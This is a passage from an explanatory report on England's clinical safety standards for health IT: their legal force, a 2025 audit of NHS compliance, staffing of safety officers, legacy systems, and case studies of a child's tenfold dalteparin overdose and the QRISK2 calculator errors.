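The standards require a safety case from both the maker and the hospital, because the maker knows how the software works and the hospital knows who will use it, on which wards and alongside which other systems. Under requirement 2.5 of DCB0160, the deploying organisation must obtain the maker's Clinical Safety Case Report when it procures the product. It then writes its own case, covering what Shahidipour calls local risks, such as changes to workflow, staff training and integration with other systems.

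The duty to share the report is another difference from ISO 14971, which lets a manufacturer keep its risk file private. The manufacturer must disclose the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling, but a hospital cannot insist on seeing the analysis behind them. A hospital that reads the safety report before signing the contract can demand changes or buy something else. TEWV asks for the documents only after signing, when it has lost much of its bargaining power.

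Suppose the maker of a prescribing system adds patient photographs to the screen to reduce the wrong-record hazard. It can test that the software displays the photograph stored in each record, but it cannot make a receptionist take one. The maker must therefore tell the hospital in its report that the control depends on staff photographing patients. Shahidipour calls this a transferred risk control measure. The hospital has to assess the measure and put it into practice.

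The maker judges that a mix-up could kill one patient, and that the likelihood of this would be very low if every patient had a photograph. On PRSB's matrix, that risk scores 2. The hospital then finds, as the Boston emergency department did, that fewer than half of its orders have a photograph on screen. Its team rates the likelihood as low instead of very low, which raises the score to 3. The hospital would be wrong to copy the maker's 2 into its local report, even though the maker made no mistake.

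The hospital may also find a hazard that the maker missed. If the photographs come from the hospital's own registration system, and that system attaches one to the wrong record, the photograph will reassure a doctor who has the wrong record open. The hospital's CSO must make sure that both hazards go into the local log, and must approve the result. Top Management then decides whether to pay for more photography or accept the score of 3. Accepting it would be hard to defend under PRSB's criteria because photographs are so cheap.

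The local step remains even when somebody else has done much of the work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, general practices adopted systems to sort patients' requests by urgency, and some of these systems had national risk assessments. In its guide, NHS England still expects each practice to understand the risks and operate the controls.

Some software never enters this chain. According to Shahidipour, the standards cover a drug-interaction checker inside a prescribing system, but not software embedded in a physical device such as an insulin pump. They also exclude standalone software that is a medical device and is not part of a health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. A hospital that buys such a product may receive a list of residual risks but no safety case.

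### What "mandatory" has meant

A CSO's leverage depends on the legal force of the standards, which NHS England has described inconsistently. In its guide for general practices, it calls compliance "mandatory under the Act" (the Health and Social Care Act 2012). Its publication *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required", and studies of the scheme have used similar language. But in the consultation on revising the standards, NHS England wrote that health and care bodies must continue to "have regard to" the current versions.

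The statute supports the consultation's wording. Both standards are information standards under section 250 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*. In its earlier form, the section listed those who "must have regard to" such a standard: the Secretary of State, the national NHS board, public bodies with functions in health or adult social care, and private organisations providing care under arrangements with those bodies. Software makers were not on the list, so section 250 placed no duty on the companies for which DCB0129 was written.

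A duty to have regard to a standard is weaker than a duty to comply with it. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that providers did not have to comply if they had a justification. A hospital could therefore depart from DCB0160 for a good reason after considering it, but would breach the duty if it had never looked at the standard. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *The future of data sharing in health and social care* (2025), adds that the 2012 Act attached no consequences to non-compliance. Westminster Brief's *Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in May 2025 that information standards "are not yet mandatory".

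The pressure on makers to comply has come through purchasing. Shahidipour reports that NHS buyers routinely check compliance with DCB0129, and a company that fails the check may lose the sale. This could work better than a weak statutory duty, but only if buyers are willing to insist on compliance. Mills & Reeve cite a 2022 survey by NHS England and the consultancy PwC in which only 15% of care providers agreed that they had the contractual power to make suppliers prioritise features for exchanging data. About three-quarters felt they had too little support in negotiating contract terms. The survey was about data exchange, and hospitals may press suppliers harder over safety.

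### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Parliament has strengthened section 250 twice. Section 95 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* came into force on 7 July 2025 and replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" for nearly everyone a standard applies to. It also extended section 250 to private providers registered with the Care Quality Commission, the care inspectorate, whether or not they work for the NHS. The Secretary of State can now demand documents to check compliance, and regulations may allow waivers. Each standard must also specify who it applies to.

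The second change came from section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. It allows information standards to apply to IT providers. The amended 2012 Act also permits standards on the "design, quality, capabilities or other characteristics" of technology. This wording suits DCB0129 better than the old definition, which mentioned only standards for processing information.

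If the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to suspect that an IT provider is not complying, they can first send a written notice, which must give the provider at least 28 days to comply or supply evidence. They may also publish a statement naming the provider, after giving it a chance to respond. Mills & Reeve read the 2025 Act as also allowing fines on suppliers. Regulations may set up an accreditation scheme with criteria drawn from information standards.

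The definition of an IT provider covers anyone who supplies technology, paid or free, so far as people use it or intend to use it in connection with health or adult social care in England. A company whose general-purpose model runs inside a hospital's note-taking tool might therefore be an IT provider for that use, but it would owe no duty under section 250 until a standard applied to it.

None of this has changed the duty under the present versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160. The regulations that started the 2025 change, which TSO lists as *The Health and Care Act 2022 (Commencement No. 10) Regulations 2025* (2025), include a "saving provision", a usual legal device for keeping an old rule in place for existing cases. The old duty therefore continues, although the amended section might seem to cover both standards because "must comply" refers to any standard published under it. NHS England's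 *Information standards for health and care* confines the new duty to standards published under the amended section. It dates the change to 6 August 2025, when, according to Mills & Reeve, the regulations on preparing new standards came into force. In *NHS*, written for a diagnostics industry newsletter, Kemp (2025) likewise says that the old duty continues for each existing standard until the NHS revokes or republishes it.

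The Conservative spokesman had raised this difficulty in the April 2025 debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025* (2025), asking whether an existing standard on accessible information would need revision before it could become binding, which might mean further delay. The minister promised to reply later. NHS England's consultation document describes future revisions of the clinical safety standards as likely to use the new powers, but does not commit to using them.

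| Organisation | Duty under the present versions | Duty if a revised standard applies to it | Main means of enforcement after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trust or other public body | Have regard | Comply, unless waived | Demands for documents; for NHS bodies, the conditions of the provider licence |
| Private care provider | Have regard, if providing care for a public body | Comply, unless waived | Demands for documents; financial penalties |
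| Software maker | None under section 250; contracts may require compliance | Comply, unless waived | Demands for documents; written notice; public censure |

NHS trusts, which run most hospital software in England, would not face the fines designed for private providers. The licence condition could be a serious sanction, but only if somebody checks compliance and acts on the findings.

The government expected only a modest gain from making information standards binding. The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *Health and Care Act (HCA) 2022 Section 95 Open Information Standards* (2025), put compliance with core information standards at 42% among the care providers it sampled and 56% among IT suppliers. It predicted 14% additional compliance from legislation, against 5% from guidance. These figures are only a rough guide to the clinical safety standards because they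 concern standards for recording and exchanging data. They also rest on thin evidence, and Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the assessment was full of holes.

NHS England's focus groups thought voluntary compliance would not be enough, and they wanted better tracking of who complies and clearer consequences for those who do not. All the groups supported "maintaining" mandatory requirements, although the statute did not yet make either standard mandatory.

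## The 2025 audit of NHS compliance

No national body tracks whether NHS organisations follow the two standards, and until 2025 nobody had counted the software the standards cover. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) gives the first national figures, collected from the organisations themselves. Where data were available, 17.3% of the software in use had both the maker's safety case and the deploying organisation's own, and 70.1% had neither.

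The researchers used the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges public bodies to disclose information they hold unless an exemption applies. In February and March 2025 they wrote to 239 organisations: 187 provider trusts, which run hospitals, mental health services and community services; 10 ambulance trusts; and 42 integrated care boards (ICBs), the regional bodies that plan and pay for local care. They asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used, and how many of these had a Clinical Safety Case Report under DCB0129, DCB0160 or both. The study did not cover general practices or social care.

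By June, 204 organisations had replied. Of these, 143 answered in full, 36 answered in part and 25 gave no figures. At first, 36 organisations claimed an exemption from some or all of the questions. Thirteen of them supplied at least some of the data after the researchers challenged their refusals.

### What the organisations reported

In total, 178 organisations reported 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in use at one organisation, so a prescribing system that 40 trusts use counts 40 times. This count suits DCB0160, under which each trust writes its own safety case. Under DCB0129, however, the supplier writes one report for the product, so a single supplier that never wrote it could account for dozens of the deployments without a report.

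| Safety cases held | Deployments | Out of | Share | Share in provider trusts | Share in ICBs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% | 16.7% | 39.8% |
| Maker's only (DCB0129) | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Deploying organisation's only (DCB0160) | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% | 71.3% | 15.6% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because each has its own denominator. Some organisations could say how many of their systems had both documents but not how many had only one, and the researchers could calculate the share with neither document only for organisations that answered every question. ICBs did much better than trusts, but they reported only 285 deployments, so they barely affect the total.

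The 415 deployments with only a local safety case are odd, because a local safety case is supposed to build on the maker's safety case. The hospitals seem to have either analysed the product without the maker's report or lost the report afterwards.

The median provider trust had both safety cases for 24.5% of its deployments, compared with 17.3% of deployments overall. A quarter of trusts had both for 8.1% or less, and a quarter had both for 50% or more. The overall share is lower than the median because it weights every deployment equally, so organisations that listed more software count for more. Those organisations tended to have safety cases for a smaller share of their software. They may have had too much software to keep up with, or they may have been more thorough in listing it.

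Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for everything they used, and 16 reported none. Oskrochi and colleagues take the 13 as proof that full compliance is achievable, since one of them had 50 deployments and more than half of the sample had 50 or fewer. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because eight of the 13 were ICBs, and half of all ICBs reported three deployments or fewer. The other five were provider trusts, which can also reach 100% by taking a narrow view of what belongs on their lists.

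### From 5,982 to "more than 10,000"

Oskrochi and colleagues also wrote that more than 10,000 technologies in use lack documented assurance, and Digital Health News reported this as a finding in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. The researchers counted 5,982, then scaled up to all 14,747 deployments by assuming that those without full data resembled the rest. This gave 10,470, or 71% of the total, although the 70.1% in their table would give about 10,300. They also state that 11,502 of 14,747 deployments have no local safety case. This is an estimate based on the same assumption, equal to 78% of the total, although it reads like a count.

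The assumption is reasonable, though it could be wrong in either direction. Some organisations refused to answer because they had no central register of their clinical systems, and their safety records are unlikely to be better than average. If they were worse, 10,000 is too low. The total of 14,747 is also imprecise, because 12% of it comes from ten organisations that gave vague answers such as "approximately 300".

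The gap is large even without that assumption. Even if each of the 6,211 deployments without full data had at least one of the two safety cases, about 41% of all deployments would still have neither.

The paper's confidence interval for the 70.1%, 69.1% to 71.1%, is misleadingly precise. It allows only for chance and assumes that deployments were sampled independently. But the data came in as one list per organisation, and a single trust supplied 671 of the 9,292 deployments behind the 17.3%. The trust with the longest list, 1,115 deployments, does not appear in the compliance figures. The researchers checked whether unusual organisations were driving the average compliance rate of 34.7%. It rose to 36.6% without the longest and shortest lists, and fell to 32.2% without the organisations at 0% or 100%. Neither check deals with organisations that did not answer or that counted differently.

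### A missing document or an unsafe system

The replies show only whether an organisation reported having a document. The researchers did not read the documents, so a report as careless as PRSB's would have counted as assurance. They acknowledge that some safety cases are lightly edited templates or unadapted copies from another organisation. They also had no information about how complex or dangerous each system was, so a missing safety case counts the same whether it is for an intensive care unit's prescribing system or a tool that a single clinic rarely uses.

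The 2025 audit did not measure harm. A BBC investigation in 2024 found 126 instances of serious harm, including three deaths, linked to IT problems across 31 trusts, but it did not compare systems with and without safety cases, and nobody has published such a comparison. The evidence about harm comes from inquiries into particular systems, such as a 2026 investigation of electronic prescribing.

In *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, Pavard (2026) replies to the study that non-compliance is "a data point, not a diagnosis". He argues that without research on its consequences, nobody can tell whether non-compliance endangers patients or whether the deployment standard is mainly an administrative burden. He adds that many products may well have a manufacturer's safety case that the hospital never requested or did not keep.

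His second point is plausible for the makers' reports. One organisation told the researchers that it does not ask for DCB0129 documents when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it keeps no record of them. The supplier may therefore have a good analysis that does the hospital little good, because nobody there will know which controls the maker has left to hospital staff, such as photographing patients.

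The argument does not work for the local safety case, because the hospital writes that document itself. If the hospital cannot find it, nobody else is likely to have it. Roughly 78% of deployments lacked a local safety case.

Pavard's objection to inferring danger from missing paperwork is stronger. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the risk from systems without safety cases as unknown, but they are less careful elsewhere, for instance when they predict legal consequences "when, not if, harm occurs". They also treat the standards as a plain legal requirement, although NHS bodies have so far only had to have regard to them. Still, trusts are unlikely to have found a good reason to depart from the standards thousands of times, and a trust with no list of its clinical systems cannot have considered whether a departure was justified for each one.

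Both sides have a commercial interest. Oskrochi is head of safety at Curistica, a consultancy that sells clinical safety services, and his co-author Keith Grimes founded it. The paper declares the connection. More alarm about missing safety cases would probably bring such firms more work. Pavard's firm, 8fold Governance, also sells help with the two standards, and many of his complaints are ones a software supplier would make, such as hospitals asking for the same material in different formats. These interests are a reason to scrutinise each side's interpretation. They matter less for the raw counts, which the NHS organisations supplied themselves and which reflect badly on them.

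### Which software counts

Provider trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 deployments each, a wider range than their differences in size would explain. Of the 134 trusts that gave a number, 21 listed ten systems or fewer, and one organisation said that only its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems" fell under the standards.

Part of the trouble is that there are two official definitions of what the standards cover. The specification covers any product that provides electronic information for health or social care purposes. In NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*, written later to help people decide whether the standards apply, the test is whether the product influences, supports or manages "real-time or near-real-time direct care". Oskrochi and colleagues point out that this condition is not in the specification. A system that a hospital uses to order bandages might meet the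 first definition but not the second.

The choice of definition can greatly change a compliance rate. A hypothetical trust with 100 products, 20 of which have both safety cases, has a rate of 20% under the broad definition. If 60 of the other products have nothing to do with near-real-time care, the narrower definition excludes them and the rate rises to 50% without any new safety cases.

Oskrochi and colleagues think that organisations leave out software that belongs on the list, and that the true gap is therefore wider than they found. Pavard, by contrast, reports that organisations regularly apply the standards to every digital product regardless of risk, which the standards do not require. He also notes that "near-real-time" care means something different in an ambulance service than in a clinic for long-term conditions, so two careful organisations could classify the same product differently.

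The trust that listed three systems has almost certainly left things out, and a trust that listed more than a thousand may have included products that pose no risk to patients. The national percentage combines both kinds of list and can't be corrected without going through them. NHS England's focus groups favoured a tiered approach, with fuller requirements for riskier products, and NHS England has asked in its consultation whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. Tiers would at least let a regulator identify which missing safety cases matter.

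### Systems older than the rules

Many of the missing safety cases are for old software that hospitals have run for years without asking the maker for a safety case or writing their own. Clinical safety staff call this backlog "legacy debt". Some of the systems predate the standards, and others were installed later at trusts that were not yet following them. One organisation told the researchers that its clinical safety process began only in 2022 and that it had decided to apply it to new systems and upgrades. Another reviews an old system only after a serious incident or when somebody develops it further.

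The CSO Council, a network of CSOs, issued an advisory statement on the problem in October 2024. It argued that when a system has run for many years without trouble, "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower". In *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025), the Council's chair, Ben Jeeves, told Digital Health News that full compliance is unlikely to be achievable in many cases. He suggested that trusts give each old system a rough risk score and write retrospective safety cases only for systems whose scores stand out. The Council also recommended regular audits and an entry on the risk register that Top Management reviews.

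This makes some sense, because staff who have used a system for 15 years know many of its faults and have found ways round them. Pavard makes the same argument, and adds that hospitals will soon replace many of these systems anyway. A CSO with two weeks to spare would probably do better to work on a new prescribing system than on a pathology viewer due for retirement in the spring.

Software that seems to run without trouble may be causing problems that the hospital hasn't noticed. Oskrochi and colleagues list several faults that went undetected or unaddressed for years. In the national breast screening system, incompatible software and a failed safety check affected 122,000 women between 2009 and 2018. A hospital records system made by Cerner sent clinical orders to the wrong place for about two years, with 149 recorded instances of harm. When a referral disappears, the patient's decline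 can look like the natural course of the illness, and staff who are used to working around a fault may never report it. These cases show that years of apparently smooth running are poor evidence of safety, though they don't prove that a safety case would have caught the faults.

Old systems also change. Safehand's *When systems change but safety gets left behind* (2026) compares a hospital to an airline that buys a certified aircraft, then skips every inspection for ten years while flying it on longer routes. Hospital systems similarly spread to new wards, receive supplier updates and accumulate local settings that nobody fully records. Safehand accepts that a system can be "proven in use", but only if somebody has monitored and documented its safety during that use. Most of the software in dispute would not meet that condition. Safehand sells this kind of assessment, but its argument seems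 sound.

Jeeves has since sounded more worried. In *How yesterday’s systems are causing today’s clinical safety issues*, Dawson, Jeeves and Mullen report from a 2025 meeting of CSOs that many organisations lack a basic inventory of their old clinical systems. Often only one person or a small group knows how a system works. This makes the Council's advice harder to follow than it looks, because a trust cannot give a risk score to a system it has not listed.

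In its consultation, NHS England asks whether old systems should meet the same requirements as new ones over a longer period, meet requirements that depend on risk, or follow a separate pathway. A fourth option would let organisations do less by claiming that a system is "proven in-use". This option depends most on good records of past incidents.

### One officer for eighty systems

In August 2026 the same four researchers, including Roy-Highley and Oskrochi, published a follow-up, *Unfit for the future?*, which examined comments and unpublished staffing figures from the replies. According to the BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the data now covered 211 organisations and 14,848 technologies, slightly more than in the first paper. The proportions with both safety cases and with neither had not changed.

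The 163 organisations that could give hours had an average of about one full-time-equivalent CSO, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at ICBs. The comments suggest that these figures are too high, because most CSOs do the work alongside another job. Another 22 organisations could not say how much time anybody spent on it. Eleven described it as part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. The researchers observe that such people have the least time for the detailed work.

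The average provider trust reported 107 deployments. Divided among 1.3 full-time-equivalent CSOs, that is roughly 82 each. Assuming around 220 working days a year, a CSO has less than three days a year for each deployment, including the hazard workshop, the log, the testing of controls, every update and any incidents. If the average trust followed TEWV's rule of routinely updating each safety case after 12 months, it would have to revise about two a week for that reason alone.

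If 78% of those 107 deployments have no local safety case, the trust also has a backlog of about 83 to write. Assuming ten working days for each, which is a guess, its 1.3 officers would need nearly three years to clear the backlog, even if they did no other work.

These estimates show only the order of magnitude of each officer's load. The averages for software and for staff come from different sets of organisations, and dividing one average by another does not give the average load. A few very long lists also raise the figure. The median trust reported 49 deployments, or about 38 per officer if it had the same 1.3 officers. Deployments also vary greatly in the work they need, and one electronic record used on every ward could take more work than 50 small tools. Project managers and IT staff do some of this work. Even so, the estimates would have to be too high by a very large factor for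 one person to be able to look after all these systems in the way the standards describe.

CSOs also start with little training. Oskrochi and colleagues put it at 9 to 12 hours, much of it online and self-directed. The course listings give similar figures. NHS England advertises four to six hours of e-learning before the practitioner course, and NHS Digital's *Digital Clinical Safety training* describes the course as a single day, starting at 9.15am and ending by 3pm. About two hours of recorded videos are optional. A CSO may have decades of experience with patients but may have no formal preparation for the software side of the job beyond these two days.

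Oskrochi and colleagues, who work in the field, think that confidence matters as much as knowledge, because a CSO may have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. A newly trained nurse or pharmacist who does the job one day a week would find that hard. The power to withhold approval is much less useful to a CSO who is unsure whether the hazard is real.

NHS England is more positive, describing a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem" with thousands of trained CSOs across manufacturers and care organisations. The two accounts are compatible because the shortage seems to be of paid hours more than of certificates. If all 239 trusts and ICBs had the average of 1.1 full-time CSOs that EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives, they would have about 260 between them. Many more people than that can hold the certificate, because it takes two days to earn,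 but have very little time to use it.

Pavard doubts that hiring more CSOs is the answer. He notes that no published evidence links their number to patient outcomes, and that every clinician who moves into safety paperwork leaves patient care. He is right about the evidence, but the lack of it means little because nobody appears to have run such a study. His better argument is that CSOs duplicate each other's work. When 40 trusts install the same product, 40 CSOs write down much the same training needs and integration problems. Some of that work has to be local, but they could share the rest.

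### Why organisations fall short

Roy-Highley and colleagues identify four causes in the comments: organisations understand the standards poorly, have weak governance of their software, carry out the checks badly and treat the CSO role as an extra duty for someone with another job. They argue that each makes the others worse. A trust that is unsure which products the standards cover will not keep a proper list of them. Without a list, its CSO hears about a new system late, perhaps after the contract is signed, and spends the available hours catching up. Nobody then has time to teach the purchasing department what to ask for, so the CSO hears about the next system late too.

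This explanation is plausible and fits what CSOs report. In a 2024 CSO Council survey, summarised in Digital Health Networks' *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025), they complained of too little capacity, weak support from senior leaders and pressure to finish quickly, which can reduce the work to ticking boxes. But comments in replies to an information request are weak evidence of causes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not ask follow-up questions, and organisations have reason to explain their own poor records in a flattering way. The comments also cannot show which of the four causes matters most, or whether fixing one would be enough.

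Some of the best evidence on governance comes from the refusals. Across the enlarged set of replies, 37 organisations claimed an exemption, most often because finding the answer would take too long, usually because the information was hard to get at or no central register existed. A few cited exemptions meant for crime prevention or for health and safety, which the researchers read as a sign that the organisation did not know what clinical safety was. If a supplier announced a serious fault, some of these trusts might have to go from department to department to find out whether they used the product, though the refusals do not prove that their software is dangerous.

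The researchers and their critic disagree less here than the tone of the debate suggests. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of makers' Clinical Safety Case Reports, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share local assessments and warn each other about incidents. Pavard wants trusts to recognise each other's assessments and stop repeating them. Both proposals would be difficult without a list of which organisation runs which product. They disagree about enforcement. The follow-up proposes that the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals, should enforce the standards, and that compliance should count towards the NHS's ratings of its own organisations. Pavard would first make the standards clearer and more proportionate.

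In spring 2025, many of these organisations did not know which documents they were supposed to have. They would have had to say so if the Secretary of State had been able to use the new power to demand documents from them.

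## Two failures in use: electronic prescribing and a heart-risk calculator

Investigations of single faults can show more about harm than the 2025 audit did, because they trace an error back through everyone who might have stopped it. Two faults are well documented in public records. In one, a hospital prescribing system filled in an adult dose of a blood thinner for a four-year-old girl. In the other, a calculator that GPs used miscalculated patients' risk of heart disease, and some of its errors went back seven years.

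### Electronic prescribing in six hospital trusts

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety problems in England. In May 2026 it published *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a report on the software that hospitals use to prescribe medicines and record each dose given or missed.

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the investigators visited five trusts and met a sixth online, speaking to 29 staff. They also interviewed software makers, NHS England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs. They organised the evidence using STAMP, an engineering method for mapping who is supposed to control each danger, how they can do it and what feedback they get. Six trusts are too few to give national rates, and much of the evidence is what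 people told the investigators, but STAMP is good for finding gaps in responsibility.

HSSIB found that no national standard sets core safety requirements for designing or buying electronic prescribing software, except for software used to prescribe cancer drugs. DCB0129 does not, for instance, require the software to check a child's dose against the child's weight. Each trust therefore draws up its own requirements, often through a temporary project team whose members are unlikely to buy such a system twice. One interviewee said of the purchase that "the only thing that mattered was the price".

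This is a drawback of goal-based rules, since every buyer has to work out separately what a safe product looks like. HSSIB recommended a national framework of minimum requirements. Some of the national bodies, makers and hospitals it consulted worried that strict English rules might constrain products designed for a world market or drive some makers out of England.

HSSIB also cites ePRaSE, a national programme that helps trusts test how well their systems guard against known prescribing risks. Results differed markedly between trusts using the same manufacturer's software, and the local set-up mattered more than the manufacturer's design. This supports the NHS's decision to require a second safety case from the hospital.

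Nobody outside the hospital reliably checks either safety case. The 21 makers on the NHS's purchasing framework self-declare that they meet DCB0129, and the framework's provider does not verify their answers. Some buyers still assume that listed products are safe. Some makers cite confidentiality and refuse to show their safety documents before the contract is signed. Upgrades may also arrive with a release note but no updated safety case.

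NHS England receives no information on whether trusts comply with the standards and takes no action against those that do not. Some of its staff thought enforcement was the CQC's job, but the CQC told HSSIB that it does not enforce the standards. The investigators also could not find out how anybody would monitor compliance under the new legal powers. In HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), senior investigator Clare Crowley said that trusts are left to assure themselves that their software is safe, and that not all have the capacity to do this robustly.

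### A tenfold overdose

Of the hazards HSSIB describes, an adult dose for a child has the fullest public record. HSSIB's predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), investigated it in *Weight-based medication errors in children* (2022).

In March 2020, doctors decided to give a girl called Felicity dalteparin, a blood thinner, for a blood clot in her leg. The dose was to be 100 units per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kilograms, so a junior doctor calculated 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500. He searched for the drug in the prescribing system and chose an entry from a "quick list" meant for adults. The system filled in 15,000 units, the contents of a ready-filled adult syringe. He intended to change the number to 1,500 but did not. He typed "as per discussion with haematology" in the comment box.

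The pharmacist who checked the prescription thought the dose seemed high and looked up the correct one, but misread 15,000 as 1,500. Several nurses also questioned the dose, but the comment about haematology and the pharmacist's approval reassured them, so each check relied on an earlier one that had failed. Felicity received five doses over a weekend before a nurse noticed an unfamiliar box of dalteparin in the cupboard and investigated. A scan showed a new bleed in Felicity's brain.

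### Who was expected to control it

The maker told HSIB that it had always met DCB0129 and had issued a safety case with every release. HSIB read the safety case for an earlier release, in which the maker concluded that the product carried no unacceptable clinical risk if customers used it as specified. The maker left the hazards of local configuration to the hospital, which was supposed to test, for example, that each user saw the right list of medicines for their role, such as paediatrics. The maker had therefore come close to identifying this hazard.

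The hospital may not have been able to apply that control fully. Another trust with the same software told HSIB that it could not safely separate the adult and child quick lists because the search screen showed both. That trust instead used a function called protocols to prescribe for children. Felicity's hospital had tried to write a protocol for dalteparin, but its pharmacists could not approve it because the system could not determine how to round a dose that fell between two sizes.

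The hospital had introduced the software for adults in 2012, with three CSOs and a clinical safety assessment, and extended it to the children's heart ward in May 2019. Under DCB0160, a change of use like this calls for reassessing the hazards, but HSIB could not determine whether the trust had done so. A software maker told HSIB that a trust using adult entries for children should cover the risk in a safety case, and HSIB found no evidence that this trust had. Elsewhere, one trust had only the maker's original safety case for adult prescribing, and several others mentioned a risk register when HSIB asked about safety cases.

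The software had features that might have prevented the overdose. Trusts could set an alert for doses outside a normal range, but there appeared to be none for dalteparin. A built-in calculator could work out a dose from the child's weight, but nobody had entered Felicity's weight, and the doctor had never heard of anyone using the calculator. Checking only that the calculator existed would have missed that it was not working as a control.

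The project team tested a version for children. It then had to rebuild the system for live use, and the rebuilt version lacked some of the features it had tested. A test prescription of the adult syringe for a 15-kilogram child on the finished system should have exposed the problem, but HSIB does not record whether anybody tried one. It found that staff at several hospitals could enter potentially fatal doses as test cases without triggering an alert, while systems at some other hospitals would probably have stopped this prescription.

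After launch, staff could write problems in a paper log on the ward, but they could not recall any improvements that resulted, and HSIB was unable to see a copy of the log.

The division of responsibility had not become much clearer by 2026. Several makers told HSSIB that they were responsible for safety only until a hospital configured the software, and that the hospital was responsible for the risk after that. A medicines committee of children's doctors and pharmacists said that for prescribers on the wards "nothing has materially changed" since the 2022 report.

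### Asking the inspectorate to look

In 2022 HSIB recommended that the CQC consider making compliance with DCB0160 for prescribing systems part of how it regulates hospitals. According to HSSIB, the CQC agreed to explore the idea but replied that the root cause lay "at the design and licensing stage", outside its remit. But in its safety case, the maker had left the hazard to the hospital. The CQC planned to decide by summer 2022 what evidence to ask for, but later abandoned its plans for a single assessment framework.

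It is now writing separate frameworks for each part of the health and care sector. In 2026, HSSIB recommended that these include assurance of "ongoing compliance" with DCB0160 for prescribing software. Ongoing compliance matters because hospitals keep changing these systems. Felicity's hospital had assessed its software for adults about seven years before using it for children, so an inspector who asked only about the original launch would have found nothing wrong.

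The CQC told HSSIB that it might be able to confirm that a hospital has a safety case, but would be unlikely to assess one because of the technical skills required. Checking only that a safety case exists would probably reduce the number of missing documents, but it could also encourage paper safety, since a poor safety case would pass as easily as a good one. NHS England's digital staff suggested using ePRaSE results as evidence. These look like a better basis for inspection, because ePRaSE tests the software as the hospital has set it up. HSSIB encouraged hospitals to use ePRaSE but did not recommend making it compulsory.

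In June 2026 HSSIB's page of recommendations showed no replies from the CQC, the MHRA, NHS England or the Department of Health and Social Care. The report promotes the ePRaSE tool, and the ePRaSE team welcomed it, according to Health Tech Digital's *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool for strengthening ePrescribing*.

### The QRISK2 calculator

GPs used QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It combines facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure with diagnoses such as diabetes and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and the software firm TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system used by about 2,600 general practices.

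The fault lay in how the calculator read patients' records. Practices store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne, so TPP had to match one set to the other. TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it was integrated and that errors in the matching made the problem worse, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). In NHS England's letter to practices in June 2016 (*In full*), Geddes explained that the errors arose only when the calculator took its data from the record. A doctor who cleared the form and entered the data by hand got the right score, as did anyone using the online version.

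Suppose a patient's atrial fibrillation is recorded under a code that TPP's matching missed. The calculator would then treat the patient as having a normal heart rhythm, and might give a risk of 8% instead of 11%. A code matched to the wrong condition could also raise the score.

MHRA (2016) confirmed on 9 June that it had found code-mapping errors, that scores might have been too high or too low, and that the problem was fixed. It described the overall risk to affected patients as low. TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice, with some errors dating from 2009.

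That figure may not be a count of wrong scores. Geddes also gave about 100 as the number of patients an average practice might need to review. The review lists compared each patient's old score with a new one based on current data, so they would have included some people whose risk had changed only because they were older. The lists were also designed to find people who had crossed a treatment threshold, so they would have missed many whose wrong score was on the same side of the threshold as the correct one.

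A small error can do harm near a treatment threshold. National guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, but an error of one percentage point could decide whether a patient near the threshold was offered treatment.

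TPP described the calculator as an advisory tool, and doctors could overrule it. But *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention*, a study of patient records, found that among patients whose doctor had recorded a QRISK2 score, the estimated risk was the strongest predictor of whether they got statins. That does not prove the score caused the prescription, but doctors seem to have taken it seriously.

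Correcting the records took much longer than fixing the code. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) allowed practices to claim £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reviewed. Claims for every patient in TPP's estimate would total roughly £1.7 million. Practices had until October 2017, 16 months after the fix, to start any treatment that patients needed.

### Faults that nobody reports

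People can report an incident only if they notice that something has gone wrong. In Felicity's overdose, there was an unfamiliar box in a cupboard, and then the child was visibly ill. A QRISK2 score of 8% looks normal whether or not it is correct, and the GP has no true value to compare it with.

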